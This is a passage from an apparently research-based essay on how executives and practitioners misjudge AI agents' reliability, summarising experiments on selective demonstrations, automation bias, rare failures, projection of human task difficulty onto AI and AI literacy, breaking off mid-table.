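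A more careful viewer might allow for selection, thinking it equally likely that the vendor showed random runs or retried up to five times. Five successes should then leave the viewer with a 63% probability that the agent is the better one. They should also raise the suspicion of retries from 50% to 70%, since a perfect record is easier to get with retries. If the viewer's guess about vendors is right, these judgments will be correct on average, but too generous to vendors who retried and too harsh on those who did not. Selection therefore makes viewers too optimistic as a group only if they underestimate how much of it occurs.

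Economists have studied how suspicion of selective reporting affects honest presenters. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who can drop unfavorable observations from a dataset and a receiver who does not know how large the dataset was. Senders with a lot of data gain by trimming it, while those with little data or good results disclose everything and still face skepticism. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that the difficulty comes from uncertainty about how many extra experiments the sender could have run. If the receiver knows the maximum, the sender can account for every experiment. Similarly, a vendor could agree with the customer beforehand on the number of runs and then show all of them.

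Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, find that the best results from a larger set can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the data vary. The decision-maker in their model knows the results were selected this way, but someone watching a demonstration may not.

Test scores, like demonstrations, can be selected from several attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. An executive who distrusts demonstrations and asks for rankings may therefore still see a selected result.

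### What a demonstration does establish

A genuine success, even one the presenter picked from hundreds of attempts, proves that the agent can do that task. For some decisions, that is enough. A research team that can check answers easily may be happy with an agent that succeeds once in fifty tries.

If viewers know the limit on retries, a demonstration also lets them rule out very weak agents. An agent that succeeds on 10% of tries would complete five tasks, with up to five tries at each, only about 1% of the time. So the viewer in the two-agent example can safely conclude that the agent is not that weak, but can hardly tell a 60% success rate from a 95% one. A company that sends contracts without review would send 40 faulty contracts in every hundred at the lower rate and 5 at the higher rate.

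## Experiments on being warned of failures and experiencing them

An executive who has seen only flawless demonstrations has usually still heard that AI agents make mistakes. If hearing about errors had the same effect as encountering them, a warning in a briefing could replace months of checking, and this kind of distance would do little harm. Psychologists in Berlin studied a similar question in an experiment where engineering students used an automated aid that occasionally failed on a simulated spacecraft.

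### A warning compared with two missed faults

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) paid 24 students to supervise a computer simulation of a life-support system. The system controlled oxygen, pressure and temperature by itself, but sometimes a valve leaked or a sensor broke. A diagnostic aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the steps for fixing it. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking took time away from other tasks.

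In the first session, the students learned to find and fix faults without the aid. In the second, they practiced with it, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid caught all ten faults during practice. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told students after each practice run how well they had detected the faults.

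The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and the 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. The researchers analyzed data from 23 students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions.

| Failure in the test | Students only warned | Students warned who had also seen misses |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
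| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

The students who had seen misses were already checking more often before the first miss in the test. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid showed nothing wrong, they made about 19 checks a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

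The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed fault are consistent with 8 of 10 students in the first group and 2 of 11 in the second. A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance, but its true size is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 44% to 97% for the first group and from 2% to 52% for the second.

By the second missed fault, the warned group had almost caught up. They seem to have learned from one real miss what they had not learned from the warning. An overconfident executive might learn as quickly, but the first failure could be expensive.

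The warning in this experiment was vague, so the result does not show that experience always works better than information. The researchers said that the aid could fail, but not how often. One group then saw it catch ten faults out of ten, and the other saw it catch eight. A sensible student who had seen the perfect record would expect fewer misses. If the researchers had told that group that the aid missed one fault in five, the gap between the groups might have been smaller. The warned group was in a similar position to an executive who hears a general disclaimer and then watches a perfect demonstration.

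However, all the participants were operators. The students who had only heard a warning still sat at the controls, could check every reading and had learned to diagnose faults by hand. They lacked only the experience of seeing the aid fail. An executive may also lack the skill and opportunity to check, and makes a different decision, such as whether to have an operator. The result therefore concerns one part of distance from the work, and applying it to executives is an extrapolation.

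### How narrow the lesson was

Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students from following its wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings that would have confirmed or refuted the aid's diagnoses. Individual habits mattered more, as students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of those readings, compared with 49% for students who followed it.

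Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for faults more when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became careful about the kind of failure they had seen.

This is partly good, because it means people can trust one function of a system and distrust another. But it also limits what practitioners learn from an agent's errors. A lawyer who catches an agent citing a nonexistent court case may check every citation from then on and still not notice that the agent left out a limit on liability.

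### One failure against twenty successes

People who work with a system every day see it succeed far more often than fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, proposed that two feedback loops shape how they respond. In the first, good advice from the system raises the operator's trust, and the operator checks less. If nothing bad happens, the operator learns that checking was unnecessary and does even less of it. A failure sets off the opposite loop, which the researchers expected to be stronger.

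They tested this with 88 engineering students, using a version of the aid that made the repair itself once a student confirmed its diagnosis. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
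|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure seems to have made students much harder to mislead, but the evidence is not strong. There were only 11 errors in total, and a gap at least this wide would occur about 5% of the time if the early failure made no difference.

The longer run of successes did not make students more careless, which surprised the researchers. Five students out of 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and six did after 5. That counts against the idea that practitioners inevitably grow complacent as successes accumulate. But the longer run lasted only two hours. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch note in their fuller report of the experiment, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), that such habits usually develop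 over months and years.

Students also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had experienced the early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered. A survey that asked only about trust would have missed this lasting change in how they used the aid.

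The fall in trust may have been an overreaction, since an aid that gives one wrong diagnosis and then 20 correct ones is right about 95% of the time. But a trust rating is not an estimate of a success rate, so the experiment cannot show which students judged the aid's reliability more accurately.

The share of people misled also varied widely between similar experiments. In a companion study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), which Manzey and colleagues summarize, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with three quarters in the experiment on missed faults. These experiments show that trained operators can be misled, but they don't establish a rate for other groups, such as lawyers or programmers.

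### Checking without taking it in

Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed and five had opened all of them. The researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the students had seen, and four of the five could not report it correctly. Three said the flow of nitrogen was normal, when it was far too low. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid, but accepted its diagnosis and could not clearly explain why.

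Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They had found signs of it in an earlier experiment with 56 students, most of whom used one of three aids. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

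So a person can be close to the work and complete every step of checking it without noticing an error. For example, a company's records can show that a lawyer opened each page of a contract, but not whether the lawyer would have noticed a bad clause.

In the same experiment, students with an aid still identified faults faster, managed them better and reported less workload than students without one. Relying on the aid was often reasonable, even though it led to the errors.

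### Warnings that contain numbers

Decision-makers often receive an accuracy figure instead of a general warning. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how such figures affect people who can also see how a model performs. They recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own.

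The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All of them saw the same 40 predictions. After the first 20, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

Before seeing the screen, people who had heard a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the others did. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, but only about 1.4% after it. Offering ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

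In a second experiment, with 757 people, the researchers varied the score shown on the screen. When the model had been right on all 20 tasks, people who had been told it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60%. When it had been right on only 55%, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, they compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. The higher figure increased trust even after a score of 55%, so a poor record weakened the effect of the stated accuracy but did not remove it.

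Seeing a lower score than promised did not always reduce trust. In the first experiment, people who had been promised a score of 95% and then saw 80% agreed with the model slightly more often afterward. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves. The screen showed both scores, and only 3.4% of participants had matched or beaten the model. This comparison is easier for practitioners, who do the task themselves. An executive who has never drafted contracts may reject an agent for making errors in one draft out of ten, without knowing that the company's lawyers make them just as often.

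Watching a system make errors can also lead people to trust it too little. Yin and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err even when it predicted better than humans did. The speed-dating participants saw only a total and never learned which of the model's predictions were wrong. This may have softened their reaction, and it makes seeing the model's "observed" accuracy more like reading a line in a report than repairing a bad contract.

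Twenty tasks are also a small sample, and Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model because of a few early results.

A single accuracy figure also leaves out where the errors occur. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the effect of giving people that information. Their 225 participants identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. One group worked alone, and a second saw an AI's predictions and was told that the AI was 90% accurate. A third group also saw notes on the cases that the AI handled badly, such as two species that it usually confused.

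People given the AI and the notes classified reviews and birds more accurately than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, where unaided people were already right about 90% of the time. The evidence that the notes added to the AI's benefit is weaker, because they did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with giving people the AI without notes. The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI tended to confuse. People who had the AI but no note did worse on these birds than people without the AI, and adding the note eliminated that drop in accuracy.

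The notes helped less when people could not act on them. Someone who learns that the AI often misjudges short reviews still has to decide whether a particular short review is fake. An executive could read an accurate list of an agent's weaknesses in contract law and be no better at finding a bad clause, though the list might help the executive decide which contracts a lawyer should read.

The notes changed how some participants used the AI but did not detectably change their ratings of how much they trusted it. In the spacecraft experiments, too, what people did differed from what they reported.

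### Why expertise does not remove the problem

Two missed faults in one afternoon can change how students work, but professionals with years of experience can still become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency in both experts and novices, which simple practice did not overcome. They also found automation bias in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

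That conclusion seems to contradict the results of the Berlin experiments, which Manzey also helped to run. They are consistent if training reduces errors without eliminating them. Even after students had seen the aid miss faults during practice, 18% of them overlooked each miss in the test, and most followed the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder that tested how pilots, rather than students, responded to ice building up on an aircraft. Compared with having no automated aids, pilots made more correct decisions when the aids were right but did worse when the aids were wrong, even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted the wrong advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was.

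Parasuraman and Manzey find that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. Practitioners are often in this position. A lawyer who reviews an agent's drafts between client calls knows more about contracts than the chief executive does, but has too little time to apply that knowledge fully to each draft. Working closely with an agent gives people a better chance to learn how reliable it is, but the workload that comes with that closeness can keep them from doing so.

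### Rare failures look different from close up

Experience may also mislead practitioners when failures are rare. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that, according to the information given to parents, causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Doctors know this number too, but they have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, so parents and doctors may disagree about the risk even though both have the facts right.

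The researchers tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half read the odds of various gambles, while the other half had to discover the odds by pressing buttons on a screen, with each press showing one possible result. They could press as often as they liked before choosing for real money.

In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. It was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned by sampling. Across the six problems, students who sampled chose as if rare events mattered less than their true odds warranted, while those who read the odds chose as if they mattered more. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

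Much of the gap came from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each option, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its odds. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

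Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's samples predicted the final choice 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few results a person saw, so they could give it too little weight even in a large sample.

Researchers disagree about which explanation matters more. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a 2006 paper by Fox and Hadar that attributed the gap to sampling error, meaning that people had not seen the rare event often enough. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. If sampling error is the whole cause, a lawyer who has reviewed 3,000 drafts should have a fair idea of how often serious faults occur, but if recency also matters, the same lawyer may become too relaxed after several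 months without seeing one.

An executive at a demonstration learns from experience, as practitioners do, but from a much smaller sample than the lawyer's. An executive who instead receives an accurate failure rate is closer to the students who read the odds, and might give a rare disaster too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues' work therefore predicts that distant people will err in different directions depending on what they are shown.

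For very rare failures, an accurate report may be the only way to learn of the risk in time. A slide from a US National Academies event describes a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users as one that the typical user "never" meets. If an agent made a disastrous error in one contract out of a thousand, a lawyer who reviewed 200 contracts a year would have an 82% chance of seeing none that year. A company with 100 such lawyers would have about 20 of these errors a year. If the lawyers who received the faulty contracts noticed and reported the errors, a manager who collected the reports could know more about this danger than most of the lawyers did.

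## Experiments on generalizing from AI answers and on knowledge of AI

Managers can use error reports to judge the work an agent already does, but many deployment decisions concern work it has not done yet. An executive who has watched an agent renew a supplier's contract may have to guess from that whether it should also draft employment agreements. Several experiments have studied how people make such guesses. Others have tested whether people who know more about AI in general rely on it more wisely. If they do, a company could correct its executives' judgment with a course on AI, which costs much less than months of checking output.

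### How one answer changes expectations about others

A more capable system can do worse in practice than a less capable one if people give it tasks it fails at. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) illustrate this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* with two imaginary language models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes, but a user impressed by the second gives it all kinds of mathematics, and it gets the single-variable questions wrong.

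The researchers prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models if one correctly answers every question the other gets right, and neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some way of choosing questions would make the better model look worse. Only experiments can show whether people choose questions that way.

Vafa and colleagues therefore surveyed people on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

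For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To collect more informative cases, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly used those pairs in later rounds. BERT predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about color did little to raise expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

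Participants made some inferences that were reasonable but wrong. Those who saw a model correctly track soccer players as they swapped positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved the first puzzle and failed the second. It also worked out a quantity in economics correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Finally, the researchers compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the real answers of eight models. They used a score that rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. Right and wrong answers count equally for a user who hands a model any question it is more likely than not to get right. For a user who requires 99% confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much. The table shows three of the models' scores, where higher is better.

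| Model | User requires 50% confidence | User requires 90% | User requires 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4, the most capable of the eight | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but worst at 99%. This is likely because it answered more of the first questions correctly. Each correct answer raises expectations, including for questions the model will get wrong, and at 99% the score depends almost entirely on those questions.

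At 99%, the eight scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392, and each comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order of the models could be partly luck. The scores imply that, for any of the models, people would see a slightly better than 60% chance of success on a question the model is about to fail. The score adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so GPT-4's low score means that people would be slightly worse at anticipating its failures. It could still make fewer mistakes in total than a weaker model doing the same work.

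### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute these inferences to what they call human projection. When people judge a student, they assume that the student has a general level of ability and that problems vary in difficulty. They therefore reasonably treat solving a hard problem as strong evidence of ability, and failing an easy one as strong evidence against it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge AI the same way, using a task's difficulty for humans as a guide to its difficulty for AI. In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI is λ*h* + (1 − λ)*a*, where *h* is the task's difficulty for humans, *a* is its true difficulty for AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the projection.

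They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults on Prolific who got a problem wrong, and they gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, so human difficulty did not help predict which ones it would fail.

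Then 911 people, who did not know this, each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Problems | Average estimate for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest for people | About 90% | About 80% |
| Hardest for people | About 65% | About 80% |
| All problems | 80% | 82% |

On average, people were almost exactly right about ChatGPT's success rate, but they were wrong about which problems it would get wrong. A company that followed these estimates would check ChatGPT's work too little on easy problems and too much on hard ones.

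Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. As problems got harder, these estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. But participants also expected ChatGPT to be better at mathematics than a person, so the difference does not necessarily mean that people project only half of human difficulty onto AI. Among the tenth of the 222 with the highest opinion of human ability, Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope as for ChatGPT.

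The researchers also tested how a single result changed people's expectations. About 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. The results imply that after a success, expectations rose about 13 percentage points more if the solved problem was hard for humans than if it was easy. After a failure, expectations fell about 5 points more if the problem was easy for humans. ChatGPT was equally likely to solve either kind, so the problem's difficulty for humans should have made no difference.

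The participants were predicting performance on hard problems, where people had started out too pessimistic, so a large rise in their predictions may have brought some of them closer to the truth. The result therefore does not show that success on a hard problem always makes people too optimistic. The danger of overoptimism is greater on easy tasks, where expectations were already too high.

### Learning from sixty results

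With more feedback, people might discover that a problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how well an AI will do on it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to either a human or an AI. Half the problems were easy for humans (marked blue) and half were hard (marked green). After each assignment, participants learned whether their choice had solved the problem. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to assign the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI.

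After the 60 problems, participants chose who would handle ten more of each color. For half of them, the researchers had given the AI a name, made it appear to type out its answers and described it in human terms. In this group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% found the best policy. The researchers presented the AI to the other half as a neutral "black box". In that group, 15% chose it for everything and 73% found the best policy.

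Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the human-like presentation strengthened projection. But people in the black-box group also had lower expectations of the AI in general, which could by itself explain why fewer of them used it for everything. The researchers do have some evidence for their interpretation, since people who saw the human-like version were more likely to think that an AI good at one color would be good at the other.

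The mistake also made little difference to the number of problems solved. Out of 20 problems, the best policy would solve 14.4 on average, using the AI for everything would solve 13.2, and using only humans would solve 10.1. Participants therefore had little reason to look hard for the best policy. In a law firm, the same mistake could put an agent in charge of simple but important checks that a clerk does better.

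The researchers' theory predicts that a firm will end up using AI for everything or for nothing, even if a mixture is more profitable, when it assumes that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI and learns only from the tasks it assigns. The experiment found a less extreme outcome. More than half of the participants in each group chose the mixture, so many people learn from detailed feedback that AI's strengths differ from humans'. An executive who sees only an overall success rate doesn't get that feedback.

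### Mistakes that no person would make

People can also become too pessimistic about an AI when it makes a mistake that looks stupid. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it mismatches a question, it gives sound advice on the wrong subject.

The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but one answer's mistake was more understandable than the other's. For instance, one parent who asked which brand of car seat to buy received advice on where to install the seat, and another received advice on brands of baby food. Other parents rated the answers beforehand to confirm that they were equally useless and that one mistake was more reasonable.

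In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five conversations. The first three had good answers and were the same for everyone. The last two had useless answers, and half of the parents read ones with reasonable mistakes while the rest read ones with unreasonable mistakes.

| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
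| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The unreasonable mistakes also lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's success rate 80% more than the reasonable ones did. The difference in later use is less certain because it comes from only about 15 parents in one group and 6 in the other.

The articles were free and of good quality, so choosing them was not clearly an error. But the result shows that people react to how strange a mistake looks as well as how much harm it does. A parent can see at once that advice on baby food does not answer a question about car seats. A plausible but wrong answer about car seats would be more dangerous but might cause less alarm. Similarly, an agent's supporters may be more embarrassed by a contract that names the wrong country in its first line than by one with a subtle gap in its liability clause, even though any reader would catch the wrong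 country.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2025), Raux summarized the work by saying that people overreact "to both hard successes and easy mistakes". A vendor can therefore make an agent seem more reliable than it is by demonstrating it on an impressive task. Screenshots of absurd errors, which spread easily online, have the opposite effect. Practitioners overreact in these ways too, but someone who has watched an agent do a particular job many times has less need to guess how well it will do.

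### Tests with newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so their failures provide little evidence about current systems. The habit of judging AI by human standards may well outlast those failures. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) found a similar habit in a different setting. They paid people to make economic choices, for example about risk or sharing money, and to predict what a generative AI would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was substantially closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. An executive who lets an agent negotiate or spend money may wrongly assume that it will take only the risks the executive would, even if the agent never fails at a task.

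Judging newer models by what humans find difficult is misleading on some tasks but not on others. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". But *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, found that they were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. An expert who used human difficulty to judge the models' predictions in that field would have been broadly right.

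As models improve, they may fail less often but become even harder for people to anticipate. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday reasoning and found that they made similar errors. The most capable models were more accurate, with GPT-5.2 answering 87% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 71% for people. However, these two models' answers matched people's less closely than some weaker models' answers did.

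*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI will generalize between tasks are "dramatically off the mark" because AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work. Its example is a coding agent that built a sophisticated chess application but filled it with invalid endgames. The paper does not measure how far off people's intuitions are.

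*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests correcting these intuitions by teaching people about AI and giving them plain reports of how a model is likely to behave. That proposal assumes that people who know more about AI rely on it more appropriately.

### Does knowing about AI prevent overreliance?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures with a time limit. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

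They also scored each person's background in AI by combining a two-question quiz, exposure to the subject through news, friends or work, and experience with programming and AI products. They expected people with the least background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with the most to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

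The share of people who changed their answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion, then automation bias, then a levelling off. The pattern resembles MacKenzie's curve in that trust is greatest in the middle, but it varies with knowledge of AI rather than distance from the work.

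That interpretation is unproven because the researchers counted every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake. People in the middle group may have followed more bad advice, more good advice or both.

The two ends of the curve are also hard to tell apart. The researchers' fitted formula gives 16% only for a background score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%. The best-informed people therefore changed their answers roughly as often as the least informed, yet the researchers describe one group as balanced and the other as averse. Few people were at the top end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

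Another result is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's advice. The share of their changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Where executives would fall on the curve is unknown. The rise was most pronounced for familiarity, a measure of how people had encountered AI. On this measure alone, the rate of changed answers rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. An executive who follows AI news closely but has never built or tested a system might well be near the peak. But the study sampled the general public and tested whether people accept advice on a single picture, not how they decide where to deploy a system.

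### West Point cadets compared with the public

In a follow-up study reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where all students learn about AI and its military uses. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets had a much higher average score for AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and were more skeptical of AI. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

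The table gives results for the easier pictures, in which a careful person could work out the right answer without help.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, so they understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

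The third row, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, is probably a poor measure of aversion. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so if people had rejected correct advice in 45% of all rounds, they would have rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. The figure seems to include rounds in which people had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

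The cadets clearly followed wrong advice less often, but their knowledge of AI may not be the reason, since they were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing because there were only two possible answers. Someone who cannot tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one has little reason to overrule an AI. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

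The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the years of publicity that followed gave the cadets far more opportunity to see AI make mistakes. The researchers reply that the task did not change and that the average person still knows little about AI. The cadets were also all at one American academy and 72% were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43% were men. Cadets changed their answers less often in general, in 14% of rounds compared with 23% for the public, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a reluctance to change their minds at all.

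The study's analysis does not support AI knowledge as the cause, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets' advantage could have come from their military training, their skill with the pictures or the way West Point selects its students.

Sometimes the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and sometimes it was still being tested. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers in the first case, but members of the public of the same age responded almost the same way in both. The cadets' response is encouraging for companies that test their agents, but reporting how thoroughly an agent was tested benefits an organization only if readers take that information into account.

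Expertise in the task also gave people some protection against wrong AI suggestions in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When an AI suggested a wrong label without any explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the public's. The two groups did not differ significantly when they had no AI suggestion, so the tutors' advantage was in resisting bad advice.

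### Enthusiasm for AI among people who know little about it

Horowitz and Kahn's least informed participants relied on AI less than those with moderate knowledge. *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports a contrasting pattern among consumers. In data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. People in four surveys expected the opposite.

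Longoni and her two coauthors found that differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain why those who knew less about it were more inclined to use it. They attribute this inclination to a sense of magic. When AI does something that appears to need human qualities, it seems magical to people who know little about it, and their awe makes them want to use it.

Two differences help reconcile these findings with the aircraft study. The enthusiasm depends on the task seeming to need distinctly human qualities, and matching the shape of a wing to a chart probably does not seem to need them. Wanting to use a product is also different from accepting its advice over one's own answer.

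The result suggests that an executive far from the work might estimate an agent's success rate correctly and still deploy it too soon out of wonder at what it can do. If so, showing the executive a more accurate figure would not help much. The studies were of consumers, however, and a chief executive who buys an agent for a whole company has advisers and is accountable for a budget.

### More skepticism or better judgment?

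People with experience of AI might follow bad advice less often simply because they follow any advice less often. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, collected data that can test this explanation. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

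| When the AI disagreed with the person | No AI experience | AI experience |
|---|---|---|
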